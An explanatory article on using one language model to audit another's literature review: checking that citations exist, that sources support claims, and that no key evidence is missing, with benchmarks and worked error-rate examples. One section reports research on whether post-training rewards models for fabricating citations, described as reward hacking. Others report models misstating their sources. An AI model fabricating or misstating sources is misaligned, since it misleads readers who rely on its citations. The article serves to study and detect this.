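# Using one language model to audit another's literature review for missed and misstated evidence

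## What it means for one model to audit another's literature review

A literature synthesis draws conclusions from many studies and cites them. Examples include systematic reviews in medicine and the cited reports that AI research tools write on request. A language model that writes a synthesis is the *generator*. A second model that checks the text and marks doubtful claims is the *auditor*, which many papers call a judge, a critic or a verifier. The person who has to decide what to believe relies on both models, because she will not read every cited source, let alone the literature that the generator left out.

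People bring in a second model to save time. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a framework for research that people and AI carry out together, points out that AI may produce a literature review within moments, while establishing its reliability may mean reading the original sources. A review may cite a hundred of them, and reading them takes just as long when the review turns out to be sound. As a rough guide to the hours involved, graduate students with reviewing experience took 95.6 minutes on average to review one paper unaided in *FactReview* (2026), a test of a tool for checking the claims in scientific manuscripts.

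### A case of scalable oversight

Researchers who study how to supervise AI call this kind of problem *scalable oversight*. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of what a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents this alongside an older definition by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which concerns making effective use of limited human oversight. The older definition fits literature audits better, because a specialist could check every citation in a synthesis but nobody has the weeks it would take.

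*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model can help because confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. If a model flags that claim 62 reports a result for the wrong age group, a person can confirm the mistake in a minute or two, but finding it unprompted could mean reading everything. In the paper's experiment, people looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more of them when they had a model's critiques. But those people had the whole source passage, and the passages were short. A literature synthesis rests on many long documents, and some of the relevant ones may be missing from the file.

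Testing one model's audit of another requires someone who knows the right answers. Bowman and colleagues propose *sandwiching*, in which non-experts work with a model that is more capable than they are but less capable than experts, and the experts judge only the final result. In their trial on multiple-choice questions, people who talked with an unreliable assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Reference answers are harder to get for literature reviews. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) notes that a test needs a body of literature whose contents are fully known and reviewers who know it well enough to spot a plausible error, and that recent studies rarely have both.

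Much oversight research aims to produce signals for training models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers the more ordinary situation after deployment, when a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the human does the check incorrectly, and both rates also matter for a literature audit. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using the more formal oversight protocols in production.

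### Existence, support and omission

A model auditing another's literature review checks whether each source exists, whether it supports the claim that cites it, and what the review left out. These checks need different methods, and a good score on one is only weak evidence of a good score on the others.

An audit can check whether each cited source exists. Suppose the synthesis cites a 2019 article by "Marlowe and Finch" in a real journal, but the journal never published it. A database lookup can show this without anyone judging the content. Invented references are the best-known failure of AI-written reviews, though counts vary widely between systems. Al Kalbani and colleagues found none in the searches and syntheses they scored in summer 2026.

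*Misstated evidence* is a claim that its cited source does not support, or supports only partly. For example, a literature review might state that a daily nap improves recall in people over 65 and correctly cite a real trial, but the trial's participants were university students. Finding such errors takes a *support check*, which tests whether the source's text entails the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, checked whether several models' citations were real and whether they supported the claims. Of 3,342 real citations from DeepSeek-V4, a judge model rated 41.2% as supporting the claim, 45.8% as partly supporting it, and 13.1% as the wrong paper. The judge read only titles and abstracts, which may explain some of the partial ratings.

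Suppose every remaining citation in the nap synthesis is real and accurate, but the synthesis omits the largest trial on the subject, which found no benefit. That trial is *missed evidence*. The auditor has to search for it, because there is no citation to check. Large omissions are common. The best of five tools that Al Kalbani and colleagues tested found 42 of the 102 articles in a published human-written review, and 82 once the researchers had logged it in to a university library. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports that, in a test on heart-muscle biochemistry, the leading research agent missed about half of the references that experts had collected.

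A synthesis can do well on all of this and still be wrong. Al Kalbani and colleagues worked with the literature on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. One AI-written synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer. Several published articles say the same, so the claim would pass a support check against them. But it contradicts the original 1968 definition of the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer. An expert caught the error because they knew the field's history.

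### How often people and models misstate their sources

Human authors regularly misstate their sources. The best figures come from medicine, where researchers have spent forty years comparing journal articles with the papers they cite. They distinguish minor errors, such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients, from major ones, where the source does not support the claim at all. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4% of references involved an error, 11.9% a major one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies covering some 32,000 quotations and estimated an error rate of 16.9%, with 8.0% major.

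The apparent improvement comes from a change of method. Papers cite each reference 1.56 times on average. The earlier analysis mostly divided errors by the number of references, while the later one divides by the number of quotations, estimating it where a study had not reported it. The new method gives 17.0% for the 28 older studies, and Baethge and Jergas also found no trend over time. Error rates vary widely between studies (the 95% prediction interval runs from 5% to 46%), and most of the studies examined original research articles, not reviews. None measured missing citations, so these figures provide no human baseline for omissions.

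*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart for AI-written reports. The researchers had 14 models search the web and write cited reports, using a pool of 130 research questions. Software split each report into pairs of claim and citation. For each pair, the researchers tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether it supported the stated facts. The 11 leading commercial models did well on the first two tests, with at least 94% of links working and at least 80% of pages relevant. On factual support, they ranged from 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5), and three open models scored between 24% and 51%.

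Claims were less well supported when the models could search more. Onweller and colleagues capped tool calls, meaning searches and similar actions, at levels from 2 to 150. Across that range, support for GPT-5.4's claims fell from 79% to 17%, and was already down to 46% at ten calls. Support for Claude Opus 4.6's claims fell from 80% to 58%. The average drop was 42 percentage points, but the rates of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout, so a reader who clicked a few links and found pages on the right subject would not notice the decline.

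Onweller and colleagues suspect that models lose track of which fact came from which source as the number of sources grows. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study of where errors enter multi-agent research systems, gives some support for this. In one system, a component that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences. In another, a component that summarised all the documents a query returned made mistakes in 62.0%. The two systems use different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. In the second system, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose in the agent that assembles the report. Roughly 31% of that agent's errors were unsupported content, and the rest were citation mistakes on content that its inputs did support, so a statement that fails a support check is not always false.

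The 39–77% support found for models and medicine's 16.9% error rate were measured too differently to show that models are far worse than doctors. Onweller and colleagues used a model as the judge, calibrated against a manual review of 50 to 100 of its verdicts, and counted a fact as unsupported when the source left it uncertain. Their software also assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover. Such choices can change the results substantially. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) separate confirmed mismatches from claims that nobody could verify. In one audit of 43 claims about earlier work, they found one mismatch and four unverifiable claims, so the failure rate is 2% or 12%, depending on whether unverifiable claims count as failures.

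Later evidence is more favorable. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave newer models the PDFs of all 102 articles. Two experts who did not know which tool had written each synthesis judged the results largely accurate, with average veracity scores between 3.6 and 4.3 out of 5. Supplying the documents prevents many of the problems of an open search.

### Claim-level auditability

Some texts are much easier to audit than others. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that research agents should aim for *claim-level auditability*, meaning that each key claim should link to the specific evidence behind it and take far less effort to check than to produce. The checker may use only the agent's output, a structured record of how sources led to claims, and the sources themselves. The paper's examples suggest that an audit should take much less effort than doing the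 research by hand. This is a more sensible comparison than the model's own effort, since a model generates a report in minutes and checking it could not take far less.

One proposal uses four measures. *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims that a reader can trace back to sources. *Provenance soundness* is the share of claim–source pairs in which the source entails the claim. *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses, and *audit effort* is the average number of minutes an expert needs per claim. In a worked example, an opaque system draws three claims from four sources. One claim is traceable (coverage 0.33), one of the four claim–source pairs is sound (soundness 0.25), and the report discloses neither of two conflicts (transparency 0).

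These measures cover misstated evidence well but missed evidence poorly. Rasheed and colleagues count conflicts only among sources that the agent retrieved. If the generator in the nap example never found the large negative trial, its report could still score perfectly on the first three measures. An auditor working from the same record would miss the trial too. Rasheed and colleagues observe that reviewer agents often do work from the writer's record, so they test only whether the report is consistent with itself.

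### Reading an auditor's error rates

Suppose a synthesis contains 200 cited claims, 30 of them misstated. This 15% error rate is close to the medical figure. Suppose also that the auditor misses 10% of the misstated claims and wrongly flags 10% of the 170 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Sound | 17 | 153 | 170 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

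The *detection rate* is the share of real errors that the auditor flags, here 27 of 30, or 90%. The *miss rate* is the remaining 10%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound claims that the auditor wrongly flags, here 17 of 170, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 27 of 44, or 61%. An auditor that correctly classifies 90% of errors and 90% of sound claims can therefore still raise more than one false alarm for every two real errors.

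Precision depends on how many errors there are to find. If only 10 of the 200 claims were misstated, the same auditor would raise 28 flags, 9 of them correct, and precision would fall to 32%. If 100 were misstated, precision would rise to 90%, but the auditor would miss 10 errors.

If checking a claim takes a person five minutes, the audit cuts the work from nearly 17 hours for all 200 claims to under four for the 44 flagged ones. Of the 156 claims that passed, 3 are wrong, so the error rate in that group is about 2%, compared with 15% for all 200. But if the auditor's misses are independent of one another, its chance of catching all 30 errors in the synthesis is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%.

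Spot checks do not close that gap. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models partial checks and finds that, with a fixed checking budget, a successful check is weaker evidence about the whole document as the document gets longer, especially when errors are sparse. In the running example, three of the 156 passed claims contain errors. A person who picks 20 of the 156 at random and checks them perfectly will find nothing wrong about two times in three.

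These calculations assume that the miss rate measured on a benchmark holds for this generator's errors, which may not be true. Benchmark builders often create errors by altering correct claims, and altered claims can be easier to judge than natural ones. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, tested an automatic checker on both kinds and found 88.5% accuracy on claims altered by negation or changed numbers, but 77.0% on the original claims. Accuracy is not the same as detection rate, so the gap does not convert directly into missed errors, but it suggests that a benchmark may understate the miss rate. If the auditor in the example missed 40% of this generator's errors, perhaps because the two models tend to make the same mistakes, it would catch 18 and leave 12 among 165 passed claims. The person reading its report would see 35 flags instead of 44, and could not tell from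 the report that the auditor had missed more errors than expected.

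## Checking that the cited sources exist

An existence check looks for the publication that a reference describes. Ordinary software can do this for most references, because most real articles have a record in a public database. The few percent that match no record are harder to check. Some are invented, but many describe real works and went unmatched because the software misread the reference or the databases don't include the work.

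### From reference to verdict

The software starts by splitting each reference into a title, authors, a year and any identifier, such as a DOI (an article's permanent registration code). Fixed rules can do this for common formats. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that uses a language model only when its rules cannot find the main fields.

Errors in the checking process can make real citations look fabricated. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, withdrew an earlier finding that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. The original software had read the references from PDFs, where a lost space could join a DOI to the text after it and stop it from resolving. None of the 939 citations it flagged was fabricated. For the new audit, İlter took the references from the surveys' source files.

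The software then queries databases. İlter's program looks up the DOI or the number from arXiv, a preprint server, and compares the registered title with the cited one, since a real identifier may belong to a different work. If that fails, it searches by title in Crossref, where publishers register articles, and in OpenAlex, an open index of research. Titles rarely match character for character, so the software needs a measure of similarity. Khajavi and colleagues count the single-character edits that turn one title into the other:

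similarity = 100 × (1 − edits ÷ length of the longer title)

İlter uses a similar score, accepting a match at 85 and calling anything from 50 to 85 a partial match. A high score is not enough by itself, because swapping "aspirin" for "warfarin" in a long title changes few characters but can give the title of a different paper. İlter's program also requires every substantive word to have a close counterpart. For doubtful references, it compares the authors' surnames too.

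These steps need no model, and they verified 93.1% of İlter's 9,281 references. Most of the rest need a wider search, since theses, technical reports and workshop papers are often missing from the indexes. A model or a person must then decide whether any result is the cited work, and whether a discrepancy is a slip or a sign that the reference was invented, because rules handle these decisions badly. In CITECHECK, a model compares the reference with the best candidate and gives a score from 0 to 10, which fixed thresholds turn into "exact", "minor error" or "fabricated".

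A model that relies on its memory does much worse than one that can search the web. Khajavi and colleagues measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines detection rate and precision, averaged over the three labels. Without examples or web search, three commercial models scored between 55 and 69. With web search they scored between 73 and 81, and the full CITECHECK system scored 89. CITECHECK did better on wholly fabricated references (98) than on small errors (82).

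Web links are simpler to check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an 83-line tool that requests each page and, if the page is missing, looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. A missing page with no archived copy probably never existed. Across ten models and research agents, 3–13% of cited links fell into this group. When three models could call the tool while answering, confirmed dead links fell below 1%, though 10–20% of links stayed undecided for reasons such as paywalls and blocked requests. A smaller model called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

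### Why database lookup alone agreed with a human on 46% of citations

In the preregistered study *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) collected 40,840 citations that open models had produced. Software checked each citation against five databases and labelled it real, fabricated or unverifiable. Naboulsi had labelled 50 citations from a pilot run blind, and the software's labels matched 46% of those labels. Agreement rose to 96% when a judge model with web search was added to check citations that the databases had not confirmed.

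The lookup's 46% accuracy mostly reflects real works that it failed to confirm. Of the 50 citations, 44 were real, so labelling everything "real" would have scored 88%. The lookup was right on only 23, so it mislabelled at least 21 real ones. Naboulsi explains that a lookup fails in the same way whether a work does not exist or the databases do not cover it. Academic indexes do not cover US court opinions, for example. A lookup also does not check whether a real work supports the claim it is cited for. İlter's program partly addresses the first problem by recording "not found" separately from "not checked", so a query that timed out never counts as evidence of fabrication.

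Lookups also confirm some citations that are not real. The judge had not examined citations that the databases confirmed, and in a second hand-checked sample only 12 of 20 such citations were real. Naboulsi suspects that some of the others carried a real identifier belonging to a different work. İlter found a related pattern of plausible entries assembled partly from pieces of real publications, which he calls *chimeric references*. One cites a real paper, Self-Refine, with its correct arXiv number but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Because the number resolves, the reference passes a simple identifier check. Comparing authors caught only two of the nine chimeric references, partly because the altered titles often no longer led to the real work.

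The judge model is better than the lookup but far from perfect. In the second sample, it was right in 43 of the 45 cases where it overruled the databases and called a citation real, but in only 48 of the 60 where it called one fabricated. Partway through the run, the share of citations it called fabricated also rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of citations had barely changed. Naboulsi supplied all the human labels, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed.

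### CiteAudit's staged agents

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the check among several agents so that slower steps run only when faster ones fail to verify a reference. An extractor reads the references from the PDF. A memory agent accepts any reference that closely resembles one already verified. For the others, a web agent reads the top search results and a judge model compares them with the reference. If the judge model does not accept the reference, a scholar agent fetches records from Google Scholar and publishers' pages, and the judge model decides again. The memory step saves time, but it might accept a chimeric reference that closely resembles the real one already verified.

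The test data contain 6,475 real and 2,967 fake references. Shi and colleagues made 2,500 of the fakes by altering real references, and collected the other 467 from manuscripts. A reference to a real paper also counts as fake if its title, author list or another field is seriously wrong. The table shows the results on the references from manuscripts, with false alarms on the generated set for comparison.

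| Checker | Fakes caught (of 467) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 2,889) | False-alarm rate on the generated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 444 (95%) | 149 (5%) | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 (75%) | 412 (14%) | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 349 (75%) | 756 (26%) | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 (78%) | 1,379 (48%) | 0% |
| GPTZero | 338 (72%) | 1,358 (47%) | 17% |

CiteAudit clearly did best, although newer models have since replaced the commercial ones it beat. Shi and colleagues report that the general-purpose models did not reliably search even when told to. They also argue that the generated fakes are realistic, because GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 72% of the fakes in each set. That comparison doesn't measure false alarms, and for some checkers the false-alarm rate differed greatly between the sets. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the real references in one set and almost half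 in the other. A false-alarm rate from one collection of references may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another.

### How many fabricated references get published

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and the biomedical archive PubMed Central. Title matching found 95.1% of the references. A model then removed entries that were not academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search found some of those.

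Some references had failed to match before language models came into wide use, so Zhao and colleagues counted only the increase over that earlier rate as fabricated. This method estimates the number of fake references in the whole collection but doesn't identify them. By August 2025, the estimated share ranged from 0.21% of references in bioRxiv to 1.91% in SSRN. Extending the trend to December gives an estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025. Most of the increase came from papers with a few bad references among many good ones.

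Screening stopped only a minority of hallucinated citations. arXiv's moderators do not systematically check reference lists. The manuscripts they rejected had 4.5 times the hallucination rate of those they accepted, but an estimated 78.8% of hallucinated citations still got through. Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained.

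The prevalence of fabricated citations is still uncertain. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated citations among about 97 million biomedical references, or about 0.004%. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is 0.27%, more than 60 times higher. The *Lancet* audit covered a longer period and checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, so it would have missed fakes with neither. Both audits found a steep rise in fabricated citations.

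### Whether post-training encourages fake citations

Naboulsi's main question was why models invent references. After learning to predict text, a model goes through *post-training*, which teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. If raters reward answers that look well sourced without ever checking the sources, a model could learn to fabricate sources. This would be *reward hacking*, where a model scores well on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse at the goal itself.

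The study asked 900 questions of twelve versions of open models, saved at successive stages of training. Some questions called for well-known works, some for obscure ones, and some had no correct citation. On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% at the end. Across all questions, asking post-trained models for at least two citations raised the rate from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised it to only about 45%.

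Naboulsi's answer is "possibly, but not proven". He had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most steeply for obscure works, where the incentive to invent a source is strongest, but it did not. The pattern was also absent in a second analysis with three more models. Post-trained models may just be more likely to supply citations on request, whether or not they can produce real ones. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training, which the study did not do. The low starting figure also makes models without post-training look better than they are, since they seldom cited anything.

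A separate experiment shows how the incentive could arise. A simple scoring model using only surface features of citations scored post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, but only 52% of the time when both answers had the same number of citations, so it was rewarding quantity. The tested models were fairly small and had no search tools, so these rates do not carry over to current research agents. Still, asking for more citations is a safeguard only if someone checks them.

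### When fabricated references are rare

Precision falls as errors become rarer, and fabricated references can be very rare. If *p* is the share of references that are fabricated, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

CiteAudit's results on manuscripts give *d* = 95.1% and *f* = 5.2%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 references at three levels of fabrication: the 0.14% that İlter found in survey papers, the 3% at the low end of Rao and colleagues' range for links, and the 14% in CiteAudit's own test set.

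| Share fabricated | Fakes | Fakes flagged | Real references flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 14 | 14 | 515 | 3% |
| 3% | 300 | 285 | 500 | 36% |
| 14% | 1,392 | 1,323 | 444 | 75% |

When the same checker flags a reference as fake, it is right three times in four on the benchmark and about one time in 40 on the survey papers. At İlter's rate of fake references, even a checker that caught every fake would raise more false flags than true ones unless it wrongly flagged fewer than one real reference in about 700. If the generator invents no references, as in the syntheses that Al Kalbani and colleagues scored, every flag is false, and the same checker would raise about five in a list of 100.

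Few checkers come near the required accuracy. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references, and each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound ones. Janse van Rensburg (2025), in *AI-Powered Citation Auditing*, reports that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better, wrongly flagging fewer than five of 1,212 references in published papers. Most of its correct flags were for lesser faults, such as wrong years and DOIs. Only three to five references were fabricated, so there may have been about as many false flags as fabrications. Some evaluations measure detection but not false flags. *Hallucination Detector* (2026), for example, tests its checker on 100 known fakes and no real references.

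Adding stages helps because a person needs to check only the references the software could not settle. İlter reviewed 326 references to find 13 fabrications, or about 25 for each one found. That is tolerable because only 46 of the references needed a separate search. Treating the first-stage flags as findings would be a mistake, since only five of the 49 references that İlter's program marked as likely fabrications were fabricated. The other eight fabrications were among the partial matches.

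### What a passed check leaves open

A matching record does not always prove that a work exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that correspond to no real publication and exist only because papers cite them. Their method accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so a fake reference that enough authors copied could pass.

A source that exists may still be unreliable. Janse van Rensburg's agent found a retracted article among the 1,212 references, and an existence check alone would have passed it. An existence check also doesn't show that the generator read the source, or that the source supports the sentence citing it.

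## Checking that a source supports the claim it is cited for

A support check typically labels each claim *supported*, *partly supported*, *contradicted* or *not found*. Before a judge model can choose a label, software has to split the synthesis into single claims, match each claim to its citation, fetch the source and select the passages to read. A mistake in any of these steps can lead even an accurate judge to the wrong label.

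In an invented example, a synthesis contains these two sentences: "Daily naps improve memory in older adults and rarely disturb sleep at night [14]. The benefit is clearest for word recall." Reference 14 is a study of 3,000 people over 60. In the whole group, nappers did no better on memory tests than non-nappers. Among the 400 who slept less than six hours a night, nappers remembered more words from a list. The synthesis presents this association in a subgroup as a general effect. The study also did not record whether naps disturbed sleep at night.

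### From natural language inference to citation checking

Checking whether a source supports a claim is, at its core, *natural language inference*, a task older than AI-written reviews. A program reads two short texts and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A woman is playing the cello" entails "someone is playing an instrument" and contradicts "nobody is playing". *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers came to apply this task to science. FEVER, a 2018 dataset, applied it to fact-checking, with evidence as the first text and a claim as the second. In 2020, SciFact paired claims written by experts with the abstracts of scientific papers.

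Two benchmarks from 2023 applied the method to text written by language models. FActScore splits a long text into "atomic" facts and reports the share that a source supports, so one wrong date doesn't make a whole paragraph count as false. ALCE checks whether the passages cited for a sentence together entail it and whether each passage contributes. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* that both benchmarks used a single inference-based scorer and a fixed collection of documents. Auditors now mostly use general-purpose language models as judges. These can read longer evidence and explain their verdicts, but the verdicts depend on how the instructions are worded.

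### Splitting the text and finding each claim's citation

The first sentence of the nap example makes two claims, one about memory and one about sleep at night. If the judge gives a single verdict on the whole sentence, the auditor can't tell which claim failed. The splitter also has to make each claim readable on its own, so "the benefit" in the second sentence becomes "the benefit of daily naps for older adults' memory". This rewriting can introduce errors. If the original sentence had begun "In people who sleep badly" and the splitter attached those words only to the first claim, the second claim would be broader than what the generator wrote, and the auditor would flag an error that the splitter had introduced.

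*DEER* tested claim extraction against 728 claims that people had extracted from two reports. GPT-5-mini, which the benchmark uses because it is cheap, captured the meaning of 90.7% of them. But it produced only 5.2 claims per paragraph, compared with 7.2 for people, so it often left two claims joined together. The judge can't check a claim that was never extracted. If extraction misses 9% of the errors in a report, a judge that catches 90% of the errors it receives will catch only about 82% of the total.

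The next job is to connect claims to sources. The second sentence of the nap example has no citation of its own, although any reader would assume that it rests on reference 14. DEER sorts claims into six types to deal with this:

| Type | Description | Checked against a source? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has its own citation | Yes |
| B | Relies on a citation elsewhere in the same section | Yes |
| C | Relies on a citation in an earlier section | Yes |
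| D | Restates the report's own content | No |
| E | Needs no outside source | No |
| F | Has no source that anyone can identify | No |

In the reports examined, 62.5% of the claims in types A to C had their own citation. A checker that looked only at sentences with citation markers would have skipped the other 37.5%.

DEER recovers the missing links by *back-tracking*. A model names the earlier sentences on which a claim depends, and the claim inherits their citations. In symbols, the sources to check for sentence *i* are

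V(*i*) = C(*i*) ∪ C(*k*) for every *k* in R(*i*)

where C is the set of citations printed on a sentence and R(*i*) is the set of earlier sentences that sentence *i* depends on. For the second nap sentence, C is empty and R contains the first sentence, so V contains reference 14. Back-tracking raised the share of checkable claims that DEER could test from 62.5% to about 91%.

Back-tracking often links a claim to a wrong source. In a test on 131 claims without their own citation, its precision was 71%. A simpler method, which collects every citation within a set distance of the claim, found up to 93% of the right sources but also many irrelevant ones. When a claim inherits only a wrong source, the judge will usually find no support in it and raise a false alarm. Onweller and colleagues' software instead links an uncited sentence to the next citation, so the two tools can check the same sentence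 against different papers.

A support check cannot test claims that cite no source (Type F), yet these may be the least reliable statements in the synthesis. An auditor should list them separately for the reader, because otherwise a generator could improve its score by leaving its weakest claims uncited.

### Fetching the source

Sadeghi and colleagues obtained abstracts for 94.9% of the 412 papers cited in their test data and full texts for 80.8%. Retrieval is harder on the open web. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected answers from ten chatbots with web search and could retrieve 58.3% of the roughly 397,000 web addresses cited. Forums and question-and-answer sites blocked their software most often. Because those sites are also among the sources most likely to be unsuitable, Seo and colleagues regard the failure rates they report as lower bounds.

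An auditor needs a separate label for sources it could not read. DEER has one, which covers both paywalls and broken pages. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research agents, instructs its judge to count a source as supporting when only the title is available and the title suggests that the paper is relevant. Leung and colleagues instruct their judge to count facts it cannot verify as unsupported. A paywalled paper could therefore count for a claim under one set of instructions and against it under the other.

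A source's text may not contain all the evidence the source offers for a claim. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) tested whether YouTube videos supported the claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro cited them. The main audit used transcripts, titles and descriptions. When a judge received the video itself for 997 of the claims, about 125 moved from unsupported to supported. A scientific paper poses a similar problem when the crucial number appears only in a figure.

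### Reading the abstract or the full paper

Abstracts leave out many of the conditions under which a result holds, so DeepSciVerify reads a paper in two stages. A first model compares the claim with the abstract, and if it finds that the abstract supports or contradicts the claim, the check ends. Otherwise, the software fetches the full text and splits it into passages of 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It converts the claim and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then gives a second model the two passages most similar to the claim.

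On 91 test claims, DeepSciVerify scored 86.7 out of 100, compared with 82.2 for the best model that read only abstracts. The difference is about four claims. The abstract alone settled 67% of cases, which saved a lot of reading.

This design can miss a lost qualifier like the one in the nap example. If the abstract states that "among short sleepers, napping was associated with better word recall" and the first model classifies this as supporting the claim, the check ends before anyone reads the result for the whole group. The software looks further when an abstract seems inconclusive, but lost qualifiers are most dangerous when the abstract seems to support the claim. The benchmark can't show how often this happens, because its labels are also based on abstracts. Its contradicted claims are also fairly easy to spot, because a model wrote them by negating real citation sentences.

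Selecting passages from the full text carries a similar risk, because a similarity search ranks passages higher when they resemble the claim. For "daily naps improve memory in older adults", the subgroup result is a close match, while a sentence such as "we observed no difference in the full cohort" may rank much lower. The auditor could also search for evidence against the claim and always read the description of the participants.

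How passages are selected affects the results. When Sadeghi and colleagues had a model choose the passages, the score fell from 86.7 to 83.3, and the system accepted more claims it should have left undecided. They suspect the model chose passages that were on the right subject but did not establish the claim. In DEER's tests, giving the judge selected passages instead of the whole document lowered F1 from 91.6 to 87.3 but cut the cost from $3.46 to $0.95 per thousand claims.

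At that price, the judge's verdicts on a 200-claim synthesis would cost about 20 cents, so there is little reason to check only a sample. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks only claims that could affect which of two reports is better. Its system agreed with people on 69 of 80 choices between reports, and it did equally well when its scoring left out the results of the checks. But the better of two reports can still contain a serious misstatement, so this result is weak evidence about the value of checking each claim.

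### From evidence to verdict

With the relevant parts of the study in hand, a judge should reach these verdicts on the nap example:

| Claim | What the study found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Daily naps improve memory in older adults | No difference overall; nappers recalled more words among people who slept under six hours | Partly supported |
| Daily naps rarely disturb older adults' sleep at night | No data | Not found |
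| The benefit is clearest for word recall | Better word recall in the subgroup only | Partly supported |

The first claim leaves out the restriction to short sleepers. It also presents an association as a cause, because "improve" implies that the naps made the difference, when nappers may differ from other people in many other ways. An accurate version would be: "In one study, among older adults who slept under six hours a night, those who napped recalled more words than those who didn't, but across the whole group nappers did no better."

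Even with all the evidence, the verdict is partly a matter of judgment. One reader might say the study contradicts the first claim because it found no difference overall, while another might accept the claim as a rough summary. If the synthesis had claimed that nappers in the whole group had better memories, the study would clearly contradict it.

A judge that can only pass or fail a claim doesn't show what is wrong with it. Seo and colleagues use a five-level scale whose middle levels cover problems such as a missing qualifier or a reversed direction. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello divide unsupported claims into categories that include "overstated", "unverifiable" and "contradicted". With such labels, the person fixing the text knows to restore the qualifier in an overstated claim, and to find a different source for an unverifiable one or delete it.

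Estimates of how often citing claims drop a source's qualifiers vary across studies. Seo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge 761,495 citations and found that 30.6% misrepresented their sources. Most of these claims were missing from the source, and few fell in the middle of the scale. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello had three models judge the same 11,943 claims with the same instructions. GPT-5.2 labelled 60–66% of the claims it flagged as overstated, depending on the subject area, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast used that label for 6–18% of theirs.

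This difference accounts for most of the gap between the judges' totals. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2 flagged 18.7% of claims and the other two about 6%. Without the overstated claims, GPT-5.2's figure would be 7.4%. The judges broadly agreed on how often a detail was missing from the source or contradicted by it, but disagreed on how far a summary may go beyond its source. A single judge's count of lost qualifiers therefore depends as much on the judge as on the text.

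### Claims that need several sources

Some claims need more than one source. Suppose the synthesis contains the sentence "Naps help recall in people who sleep badly but not in people who sleep well [14, 22]", and each study supports half of it. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for answering questions about images, scores support as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none). Its *citation recall* metric scores the sentence against all its sources together, which gives 1 here. Its *citation precision* metric scores the sentence against each source separately and averages the results, which gives 0.5.

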